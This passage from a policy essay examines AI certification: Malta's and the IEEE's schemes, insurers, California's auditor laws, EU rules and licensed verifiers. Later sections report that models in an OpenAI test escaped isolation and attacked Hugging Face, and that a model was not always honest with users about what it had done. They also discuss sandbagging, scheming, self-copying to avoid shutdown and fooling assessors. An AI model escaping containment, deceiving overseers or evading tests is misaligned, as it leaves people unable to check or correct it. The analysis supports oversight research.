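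Green Seal and SCS competed more subtly. Green Seal's label required a product to meet every criterion for its category, whereas SCS mostly certified single claims, such as "10% recycled content". An SCS label could therefore be accurate on a product that was otherwise bad for the environment. A Consumers Union scientist who ran a website about such labels told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that the field was something of a "morass".

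Labels with several grades can confuse buyers too. Smart Cities Dive warns that some of these labels are so weak that a product with the top grade might not qualify for another scheme's pass/fail label. A purchasing department can deal with this by deciding which labels it accepts. The US Environmental Protection Agency helps federal buyers choose by recommending standards, including some from Green Seal and SCS.

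### What became of the first AI schemes

Cihon and colleagues surveyed seven early programmes and proposals for certifying AI systems, the people who build or use them, or whole organisations. Most relied on demand that did not yet exist.

| Programme | Expected source of demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission white paper | Law for high-risk systems, consumers for the rest | Led to the AI Act of 2024, which created no EU-wide label for low-risk systems |
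| IEEE ethics mark | Consumers | Now operates as CertifAIEd |
| Malta's AI certificate | Government purchasers, businesses and consumers | No applicant by May 2021; inactive by July 2025 |
| Australia's "Turing Certification" | Consumers and governments | Still only a proposal in 2021; Australia published voluntary guidance in 2024 |
| Queen's University course, Canada | Employers | Had not yet run in 2021 |
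| Elements of AI, Finland | Curiosity and civic responsibility | Over 500,000 sign-ups by 2021 |
| Danish label for IT security and data use | Not stated | Launched in 2021 as the D-seal |

The Finnish course attracted by far the most people, but its certificate shows only that someone completed an introduction to AI. In Germany, a national project has partly filled the gap the EU left for low-risk systems. It presented a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal in November 2025, according to VDE (2025).

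Malta's AI certification scheme offered a certificate that nobody needed. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority announced it in the *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) as the world's first national AI certification programme, and it opened in summer 2020. Most applicants had to add a "harness", software that controls what happens when the system fails in specified ways, and a "forensic node", which logs the system's activity and keeps the records physically in Malta.

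Cihon and colleagues considered Malta's certification scheme highly feasible, partly because the country had a dedicated authority to run it, but nobody had applied by the time they wrote. According to MaltaCEOs, the authority kept certification voluntary because it wanted each sector's regulator, such as the one for finance, to decide whether to require it. Unless a regulator or customer asked for the certificate, a developer had little reason to build the forensic node it required.

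The authority then changed course, writing in its *Annual Report 2022* (2023) that it wanted to work "with" innovative businesses instead of "against" them, and to put more emphasis on policy and guidance. Its *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* now has four levels, starting with self-assessment, and only the highest leads to a certificate. The OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the original scheme as inactive.

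In April 2026 the authority recognised an AI pilot project for utilities, run by Malta's environment and energy ministry. The *Mark of Credit* (2026) is for the second-lowest level, which covers supervised testing of new technology. It confirms that the ministry completed the assessment and that any problems were minor, but it doesn't give permission to operate. One part of the government assessed another, so this is weak evidence of market demand.

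The IEEE, a professional association for engineers, has had more success. According to its standards arm, IEEE SA, it first tested its scheme on an AI application at Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility group owned by the city of Vienna. Vienna received the mark in 2021. The evidence file ran to about 150 pages and included technical documents, organisation charts and minutes of meetings, according to slides published by Digital Austria (2022). Compiling such a file may be harder for a start-up than for a utility with more than 15,000 employees, but TÜV SÜD has certified at least one start-up under the scheme, the customs software company Digicust, according to PresseBox.

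The IEEE now certifies individuals as well as products, and it licenses its course material (IEEE SA, *IEEE CertifAIEd*). Certificates for individuals may be easier to sell because engineers want them for their careers. But Cihon and colleagues rated this type of scheme lowest, partly because they expected it to do little to guarantee good results.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and one is inconsistent. They rate the accuracy of outside certification of AI systems as medium in the text but high in their summary table. Medium is the safer reading because they give a reason for it, which is that assessment and enforcement can fall short in practice. Their separate feasibility rating is also a poor guide to whether anyone will apply, as Malta found.

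### Who buys AI certificates now?

Companies now pay for certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages AI. Corlytics, which sells compliance software, holds one after passing a two-stage audit by A-LIGN, according to RegTech Analyst's *Corlytics sets AI governance benchmark with global-first ISO 42001 certification*. Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced its own certificate in January 2025. Such announcements show who wants to advertise a certificate, but not how common certificates are or how many applicants fail.

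Companies have different reasons to use each of the three assessment schemes that BSI launched in October 2026. The first is for high-risk biometric systems, including those that identify people remotely or recognise emotions. Some of these systems will need an outside assessment before companies can sell them in the EU, which is the strongest reason to pay for an assessment. But BSI is not yet a notified body for the AI Act, so for now it can only help companies prepare. The EU has also moved the deadline for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so companies can put off being assessed.

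BSI's other two schemes are a performance test for chatbots and similar applications, and an assessment of product risk management. BSI has to persuade customers that the results are worth the price.

BSI's competitors in AI assessment include DEKRA, SGS, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's fraudulent breast implants, and TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary declared the Brumadinho dam stable. Both companies are still certifiers, so buyers can't rely on reputation alone to remove a certifier that has failed badly.

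The services also differ more than you would expect from their names. A buyer might see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, BSI's Mark of Trust and a Maltese Mark of Credit and think that all three mean a product is safe. The same confusion weakened environmental labels. Large buyers could reduce it by specifying which assessment they require and for what use.

### Will insurers require certificates?

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, expects insurers to play an important part. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he suggests that insurers could require independent evaluations before covering AI developers or companies that rely heavily on AI. This forecast comes from someone whose institute promotes such audits and is partly funded by the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines insurance for AI agents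 with certification against its own standard.

That combination resembles the early UL. If the company that certifies an agent also pays when the agent causes damage, it has a good reason to certify carefully. That reason weakens as the company passes more of the loss on to other insurers.

There is little evidence yet that certificates affect the price or availability of AI insurance in general. Biometric Update reports that insurers increasingly want outside evidence about AI products, but gives no example of an insurer that refuses uncertified companies or charges them more.

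To set a fair discount, an insurer needs to know how much a certificate reduces claims. Suppose 2% of uncertified companies and 1% of certified ones make a claim each year. With 100 companies in each group, the insurer expects two claims from the uncertified group and one from the certified group, a difference that could easily be chance. With 5,000 in each group, it expects 100 and 50, which is clear evidence of a difference. Fire insurers had many similar buildings to compare, but AI insurers have a short record and the products keep changing.

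Many companies may also suffer AI losses at the same time. Fires in different cities are mostly independent, so premiums from thousands of buildings can pay for the few that burn. But if thousands of companies use the same model, one flaw could affect them all in the same week. Fire insurers faced a similar problem in 1906, when the San Francisco earthquake destroyed 25,000 buildings. Afterwards, UL helped the insurers' national board develop building codes, which apply to everyone who builds in a city, not only those who want an insurance discount.

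### Do these pressures reach frontier developers?

Frontier developers have customers who can ask for certificates. A bank that buys access to a model wants to know whether the model will leak account details, and may switch developers if it doesn't get a good answer. But a certificate for the products that OpenAI sells to banks would not have covered the internal test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

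The problem is worse for catastrophes. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and has $1 billion of liability insurance. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of its models causes $5 trillion of damage. A safety measure that costs $1 billion a year would halve that chance.

| Who benefits | Most they could lose | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $5 trillion | $2.5 billion |
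| The developer | $500 billion | $250 million |
| The insurer | $1 billion | $500,000 |

For society, the measure is clearly worth its cost, but the developer would lose money on it. The insurer could offer a discount of at most $500,000 for a certificate that required the measure, far too little to change the developer's decision. These numbers are invented, and a developer may also spend money on safety because its managers care about people or fear disaster. But whenever the possible harm greatly exceeds what the company and its insurer can pay, the company still gains less financially from preventing that harm than society does.

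Governments are better placed because they buy AI and also answer to the public. A government could require in its contracts that an outsider assess the developer's internal models and security, not only the product being bought. A developer could still refuse the contract if it earned enough elsewhere, and an army or intelligence agency that badly wanted a particular model might waive the requirement.

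US law partly addresses the same problem in nuclear power. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident they must all contribute to a shared fund, so each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. But the law also caps what the industry must pay, so the public still bears the largest losses. Similar rules for AI would give insurers and rival developers more reason to want reliable certificates, but only for harm up to the cap.

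## Do the new AI audit laws apply these lessons?

In September 2026 California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI, though it still doesn't require any company to be audited. Its new laws limit auditors' conflicts of interest but let developers choose and pay their auditors and keep the findings private. A state report from November recommends much stronger rules, which would need new legislation. Illinois, Congress and the EU have taken other approaches, and several developers have made voluntary promises.

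### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September. Under the first, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant must show that it is competent and describe the tests and methods it plans to use. An IVO can charge the companies it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying only if it passes. But the IVO still wants the client's next contract, as credit rating agencies did after they agreed to charge upfront.

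The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers more auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. These audits check the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This is close to certifying a management system, so an audit may reveal little about how safe any particular model is.

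Registered auditors can't have a financial interest in the company they audit, apart from a reasonable fee, and they can't check their own earlier work. An earlier draft of the law also barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from taking one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

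The audit report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This could help expose superficial audits, but the auditor only has to give the report to the company. Neither law requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the state, so a company that receives an unfavorable report can keep it private and hire a different auditor next time.

The agency will take complaints about auditors and can remove those that break the rules, but the laws don't require it to repeat any of the auditors' tests. Gujarat's reform, by contrast, included unannounced re-checks. A regulator that relies on complaints can miss bad audits, because few people see them.

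California will also accredit auditors before it has a standard for AI systems to meet. A June draft, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have had a state commission write "minimum compliance" and "advanced safety" standards for AI systems. Under the final law, the agency sets criteria for auditors, and the auditors propose their own tests.

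Earlier drafts of the law gave developers a stronger reason to seek certification. Under one draft, a developer could defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a designated body had certified its model. A later draft weakened this defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

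Dropping the shield was probably right, because a lenient certificate could have protected a developer from lawsuits by people its model had harmed. But developers now have less reason to hire an IVO. Unless courts, insurers or customers start to expect an audit, California could struggle to attract applicants, as Malta did.

### What the November report recommends

On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order to speed up both laws. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger rules.

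The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent assessments of major developers. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The checks would cover training and development as well as release (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). A check limited to released products would have missed the internal test behind the Hugging Face attack.

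The report also suggests that the state consider assigning assessors to developers, according to CalMatters. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies so that they can continue working with them. Assignment would reduce this pressure if developers couldn't refuse the assessor. Adding re-checks and an adequate fee would make the system much like the one that worked in Gujarat.

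The report's funding proposal is less convincing. A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, but it would also make every extra audit more expensive. A levy on developers' revenue could raise the same money without discouraging them from ordering a more thorough check.

Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. State officials could order a model shut down immediately, and the developer could then challenge the order in court. The FAA has a similar power to ground aircraft, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. California's officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, which may be hard to get in time. They might act faster if the law listed some triggers in advance, such as a model escaping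 from its test environment.

None of these recommendations is law yet. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Gillian Hadfield, a professor and one of the four outside experts on the report, had already proposed licensing private verifiers, so the report is not independent support for that idea.

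### Illinois, Congress and the EU

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring annual audits from 2028. Annual audits suit matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, but they are too infrequent for models, because a developer may release several between audits.

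In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill and also sponsored SB 813, says the Act would license competing verifiers and hold them and AI companies to one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice.

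A public standard would fill the biggest gap in California's laws, but "adequate" is vague. One verifier might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and another might insist on 1 in 100,000. If the government doesn't choose between these limits, developers will. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, lets most makers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, check their own compliance. Outside assessors called notified bodies must assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. A maker of a biometric system can avoid the outside assessment if it fully applies the harmonised standards, so fewer systems may get an outside check once Europe finishes those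 standards.

A 2026 amendment, the Omnibus, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Makers will still choose and pay their notified bodies, as the implant maker PIP did.

General-purpose models come under separate rules. The voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluations, except for models similar to ones already assessed. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. This power is useful because the experts don't need the developer's invitation.

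### What developers have promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. The accord calls for them to hire external auditors a month before the deadline for minimum internal standards, so the first auditors may start work without settled criteria. The companies choose their own auditors and face no legal penalty if they break the agreement.

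Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside groups are real progress, although OpenAI chose the groups.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes terms that Anthropic has published for independent evaluation. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and have access to its most capable models. They would publish their own review and could generally publish concerns about how the developer treated them. These terms are better than California's current laws, under which only the audited company has to receive the findings.

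Evaluators who work inside a company can hear about problems early, but they may not report them, as happened with Boeing's delegated staff. They may also grow too close to the company, as PIP's auditors did. An embedded evaluator should therefore have an outside employer, a limited term and a duty to report serious problems directly to a regulator.

Evaluators also need computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for use of their models, and that OpenAI paid for them. A small non-profit could hardly afford that for every investigation. But an evaluator that needs the developer to pay again next year has another reason to stay on good terms with it.

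### How the rules compare

The table leaves out Illinois and the FRONTIER Act and covers only the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

| | California's laws | California's proposal | EU rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must undergo outside assessment?** | Nobody | Major frontier developers | Makers of some biometric systems and regulated products | Six companies, voluntarily |
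| **Against what?** | State law on internal controls, or an IVO's own risk tests | New state standards | Legal requirements, with standards still unfinished | Internal standards due in January 2027 |
| **Who picks and pays the assessor?** | The developer | The developer pays; the state might pick | The maker | The company |
| **Who checks the assessor?** | A state agency, mainly through applications and complaints | The state, which could revoke licences | National authorities | Nobody with legal power |
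| **Who sees the results?** | The developer; the public sees only auditors' details and methods | State regulators, without redactions | Authorities; the public mainly sees certificate details | No legal duty to publish |
| **What follows a failure?** | No automatic penalty for the developer | Possible emergency shutdown | No legal sale in the EU; possible fines | No legal penalty |

California's current laws have the same flaw as the steamboat law of 1838, which gave inspectors no criteria. The accord is even weaker because the companies can simply stop complying. California's proposal would correct most of the faults in its current laws, but it depends on standards that nobody has written. A bill based on it should also require random re-checks of assessors' work, because a regulator that only reads their reports can't tell which ones are false.

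The EU has the strongest consequence for failing certification, because an uncertified product can't go on sale. But this rule applies to particular products, while the incidents of 2026 involved general-purpose models during testing.

### Should licensed verifiers compete?

California's IVOs and the FRONTIER Act both draw on an idea that Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in 2023. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* summarises the idea before criticising it. The government decides what outcomes are acceptable and licenses private verifiers to check whether developers achieve them. Developers that opt in choose a verifier and receive some protection from lawsuits. A verifier can lose its licence if its clients don't achieve the required outcomes.

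Suppose the government decides that a model must not substantially help an amateur build a biological weapon. One verifier might have biologists try to get that help from the model, while another might examine the model's internal workings. If the second method misses dangerous models, that verifier loses its licence. Legislators don't need to know in advance which method is better, and the law doesn't become outdated when someone invents a third.

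Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also makes a political argument for having private verifiers establish the facts about a model, separately from the government's decisions about what to force companies to do. Scholl doubts that this separation would last. He points out that the evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics.

Scholl's main objection is that developers would look for the least demanding verifier. Before 2008, banks could take their loan packages to another rating agency if the first wouldn't give the top rating, and those agencies were also recognised by the government. The penalties for inflated ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas an agency that refused to inflate its ratings would have lost business immediately. Scholl expects verifiers to meet the government's minimum and compete on speed and price.

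Buyers might prevent this by insisting on strict verifiers, since someone buying a building wants it to be fireproof. But Scholl argues that some AI buyers will prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the risk falls on other people. New York's emissions tests had the same problem.

Fathom answers that the government would hold verifiers accountable for what happens in practice. Hadfield and Clark's version also lets a verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client. Scholl notes that Fathom's version leaves this out. A verifier that can only approve or reject would lose income every time it was strict.

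Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods, but verifiers could compete for the regulator's approval instead. Suppose a regulator re-checks the work of three verifiers and finds that they caught 90%, 70% and 50% of serious flaws. It could give them 50%, 30% and 20% of next year's work, and draw lots to decide which developers each one gets. A verifier would then gain business by finding flaws. Gujarat's pay for accuracy worked on a similar principle. However, the regulator would need a reliable way to count the flaws that verifiers missed in an AI model, which is harder than re-measuring the pollution from a chimney.

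### Is losing a licence enough of a threat?

Suppose a verifier makes $20 million a year in profit from five equal clients. If future profits are discounted at 10% a year, its licence is worth $200 million and each client is worth $40 million. One client's model should fail its audit, but the client will leave if the verifier fails it. Passing the model raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The catastrophe would happen in five years, with an 80% chance that the government would trace it to the false pass and revoke the licence.

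The expected cost of leniency is

0.01 × 0.8 × $200 million ÷ 1.1⁵ ≈ $1 million

The verifier keeps a $40 million client in return for an expected loss of $1 million. The threat of losing its licence would deter it only if the licence were worth about $8 billion. These numbers are invented, but the threat will be weak whenever the harm is unlikely and far off.

Now suppose the regulator re-checks the model within a year and has a 25% chance of finding the false pass. The expected loss is about $45 million, so being honest is more profitable. The licence is worth the same as before, but the regulator can now revoke it for bad work without waiting for a disaster.

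Rare disasters are also a poor way to tell good verifiers from bad ones. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one's have a 2% chance. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10% for the careful verifier's clients and about 18% for the careless one's. A government that waited for a catastrophe before acting would usually leave the careless verifier in business and would sometimes punish the careful one.

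Outcome-based licensing should work better for common harms, such as AI agents paying fraudulent refunds, because a regulator can compare thousands of cases. For catastrophes, the regulator could study near misses, such as the 2026 escapes from test environments, to start learning which precautions fail.

Governments may also hesitate to revoke a licence when there are few verifiers. Scholl observes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. Regulators should therefore have penalties between a small fine and revoking a licence, such as banning the person who led the audit or stopping a verifier from taking new clients for a year.

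### Does certification protect the biggest companies?

A fixed cost hurts small companies more. A $2 million assessment would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% at a start-up that earns $10 million. Large developers can also afford to send staff to the meetings where standards are written. These advantages might partly explain why they support mandatory audits.

The usual answer is to exempt smaller developers. Amodei, for example, has proposed mandatory testing only for models above a computing power threshold. But a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply. The government could then pay for the assessment, so that the model is still checked without bankrupting the company.

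To limit costs, SB 813 lets auditors reuse assessments that meet substantially similar requirements. A law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that work for ISO 42001, the AI management standard, might qualify after a review of the differences. That would save money, but the agency must not accept a certificate for good management as evidence of what a model can do.

The same problem affects assessors. California's law lets licensed accountants meet several requirements by following their profession's standards, which gives established firms an advantage over new testing laboratories. METR's investigation was expensive, so access to public computing power would help new assessors more than another exemption would.

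Tech trade associations opposed SB 813, which suggests the industry didn't expect the bill to benefit it. But they opposed an earlier draft, and their members don't all have the same interests. A certificate that shielded developers from lawsuits would have protected incumbents most, and California dropped that idea.

### Should a government agency do the work?

A government agency doesn't depend on developers' fees, and it can have legal powers to demand access and block a release. Cal/OSHA's inspectors reduced injuries without issuing certificates. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create a state commission to regulate frontier AI companies. California's existing frontier AI law, SB 53, also gives government bodies a role in verifying companies' claims (GovAI, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

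Amodei (2026) wants regulation modelled on the FAA, with testing by qualified third parties and a power to block or reverse a model's release. But the 737 MAX shows that a regulator needs expert staff as well as legal power, and an AI agency would have to compete for them with companies that pay some of the highest salaries in the world. Politicians could also press the agency's managers to approve a company's model, or to punish a company they disliked.

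It would be better for private assessors to run most of the tests while an agency sets the standards, assigns the assessors, repeats a sample of the tests and decides what happens after a failure. If assessors ran 50 major tests a year at each of six developers, the agency would have to repeat 60 to check one in five, which a small team could probably manage. The team would still need enough expertise to recognise when an assessor had tested the wrong thing. Otherwise it would depend on assessors to identify the dangers, much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

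## Could certification work for human-level AI?

If an online shop's refund agent fails its audit, the shop can switch it off. Cihon and colleagues doubted that this would still be true of AI that matches or exceeds people in many fields. People might be powerless to correct such a system after a bad result, so certification might be useful only during its development, "while humans are still in command". The argument takes up one paragraph of their paper, and it rests on three premises:

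1. A certificate is worth having only if people can act when a system fails.
2. People could not act against a system at or above human level.
3. People stay in control while such a system is under development.

### Could people act on a bad result?

Someone must be able to act on a certificate, but only when deciding whether to give the system access. A bank can refuse to connect an uncertified system to its payments whether or not it could control that system a year later.

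Whether people could act against a human-level system depends less on its intelligence than on how many copies are running, what they control and who relies on them. Companies often dismiss employees who are cleverer than their managers. Similarly, a single AI system with the abilities of a good engineer runs on computers that their owner can turn off. But if a developer ran 200,000 copies, and some of them maintained the software for shutting down the others, the copies together would be much harder to remove, even though each was still only human-level. A hospital that had replaced its doctors with the system would also struggle to switch it off.

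But an AI much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could foresee an attempt to switch it off and prevent it, for example by copying itself to other computers. Nobody can test this yet, but the pessimism seems justified for such systems.

The premise that people stay in control during development looks weaker than it did in 2021. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models inside a company grow as the models improve. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports a further worry that people may lose practical control over how AI develops if AI systems do more and more of the research. OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today. Even so, an assessment just before release could come too late.

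The argument also omits the condition that the result must be true. A system that can fool its assessor gets certified, and nobody sees a reason to act. People can probably still switch off AI at around human level, so the harder problem with these systems is finding out whether to do so.

### What ordinary certification takes for granted

Before engineers can argue that a lift is safe, they have to decide what counts as the lift. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that they draw a boundary around the parts they control and state the conditions in which the system will operate. They usually consider only its intended use, not deliberate attacks.

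An assessor can easily define the boundary of a lift, which consists of a car, a motor and some cables, and carries up to eight people. An AI worker that can do most office jobs might write programs, open accounts or hire contractors. If the boundary includes the programs it writes, the assessor has to judge software that doesn't exist yet, but an assessor who excludes them ignores some of the worst risks. Long is doubtful that anyone knows how to apply these methods to highly capable AI, because trying to do so immediately raises unsolved scientific questions.

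A developer could still give certification a defined scope by certifying the system for one job, such as processing insurance claims with a fixed set of tools. That would work for many customers, but it wouldn't cover the developer's own use of the system, which is likely to be the broadest.

AI models, unlike lifts, can also often tell when they are being tested. In 2024 Anthropic sketched how a developer might argue that a model is safe even if it could deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities or undermine monitoring. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported no evidence that released models could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways, but predicted that the potential for harmful scheming would grow as models took on longer and more important tasks.

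In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. The tests detected this, which is encouraging. But they can only detect deception that a model fails to hide, and a more capable model may hide it better.

Testing an AI model can harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Certification normally assumes that this won't happen. A crash test, for example, destroys a car but doesn't injure bystanders. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face's, which nobody had told them to target.

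Reducing the safeguards wasn't careless in itself, because it lets assessors see the worst a system could do, but it also makes the most informative test the most dangerous one.

OpenAI has since changed how it contains its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. Teams of the company's strongest models constantly try to break out so that engineers can find the gaps.

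It is hard to show that such a barrier is good enough. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 dangerous tests on a new model, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an escape. The chance of at least one escape is about 10%. Reducing that to 0.1% would require a chance per test of no more than 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 million attempts without an escape. Strict isolation also makes a test less like real use, so the model may more easily recognise that it is being tested.

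Finally, most industries learned from their accidents. Boilers exploded often enough for engineers to work out why, but people might not recover from losing control of a powerful AI system even once. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this risk nascent, and says even that word is generous. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on existing tests only because training taught it to. Cotra values outside assessors, but worries that talk of verifying and auditing has got ahead of the science.

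Developers can learn more from the failures they do have. The blogger thezvi argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a model's attempt to do something forbidden should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Counting all attempts would give researchers many more cases to study than counting only those that succeed.

### Licensing AI like a doctor or a pilot

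Societies already license people, who are general-purpose workers. No exam can cover every patient a doctor will see, so doctors must also complete supervised practice to get a licence, and they can later lose it. Airline pilots in the United States normally need 1,500 hours of flying experience, a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft and regular checks in a simulator.

Exams work for people partly because someone who has one ability usually has related ones. A medical student who can explain how a drug affects the kidneys has almost certainly learned not to invent a patient's test results. In AI models, one ability is a less reliable sign of another. GPT-4 scored well on the American bar exam in 2023. In the same year, a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT made up.

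Supervised practice transfers better. A trainee doctor treats real patients while a senior doctor watches, and a person could similarly approve each important action an AI system takes. OpenAI's move from sandboxed research to use by employees and then to public release is a rough equivalent. Trainee doctors eventually work alone because years of good behaviour are strong evidence about a person, but they are weaker evidence about a model, which may behave well only while someone is approving its actions. However, supervision of an AI system never has to end, since software can record everything the system does.

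Limits on scope are easier to enforce for AI than for people. An American medical licence is broad, and hospitals usually decide which operations a particular doctor may perform. A doctor who ignores those limits is still physically able to operate. An AI system without access to the prescription software can't prescribe unless it finds a way around the restriction.

Withdrawal can also be faster if the model runs on the developer's own servers, whereas a medical board may take months to suspend a doctor.

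The biggest difference from certifying people is that an AI model can be copied. Suppose 10,000 clinics each hire a doctor, and each doctor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous blind spot that the exam missed. About ten clinics will have a problem. Now suppose all 10,000 clinics use one AI model, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance. Most likely no clinic has a problem, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them do. The average is ten clinics in both cases, but society can cope with ten bad doctors much more easily than with 10,000. A model that many people depend on therefore needs a far stricter exam than a person doing the same job. But once someone finds the blind spot, the developer can try to fix it everywhere at once.

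The threat of losing a licence also deters misconduct. A surgeon who hides a mistake risks her income and reputation, and perhaps prison. An AI system has no career to lose, and a model with the goal of keeping its licence would have a reason to hide its mistakes. The penalties therefore have to fall on the developer and the company that uses the system, since both can be fined or lose permission to operate.

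Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, which has no real equivalent for doctors. But retraining may teach the model to avoid getting caught. Cihon and colleagues note that moral character is hard to test even in people, and a licence for a general AI worker would depend on something very similar.

The licence model therefore looks most promising for a human-level system that does one job, runs on servers its developer controls, and has a company legally responsible for it. It offers much less for a system that is allowed to do anything.

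### Certifying the developer

Cihon and colleagues recommend building certification around people and institutions, because nobody can predict which technical tests future AI will need. A developer will need competent managers and ethical staff whatever it builds. They also suggest that a scheme should expire unless someone updates its criteria, and that review boards could approve AI research, as they already do for experiments on people.

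David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, also thinks the problem is broader than particular rules. In an essay quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and need to change their culture. Thezvi agrees, because people who are determined to game a rule usually can.

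A company's culture is hard to certify because staff can learn what to tell an interviewer. Decisions that cost the company money are better evidence. An assessor could ask for every occasion on which an employee objected to a release or a training run, and check what happened next. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would count only slightly in its favour, because Sam Altman, its chief executive, described it as the normal course of business and said the model wouldn't have been good for users.

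As with other management certificates, a careful company could earn one and still build something it doesn't understand.

### Approval before training and internal use

If development itself is dangerous, someone should have to approve it at fixed points. OpenAI already has such rules for itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the framework's "Critical" level, even if the company never plans to release it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for more evidence from smaller runs that its models were aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before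 release.

Those are sensible places to stop and check. But OpenAI chooses the thresholds, takes the measurements and judges the results, so this is self-certification. Under the framework, the company's leaders can also reject its safety advisory group's recommendations.

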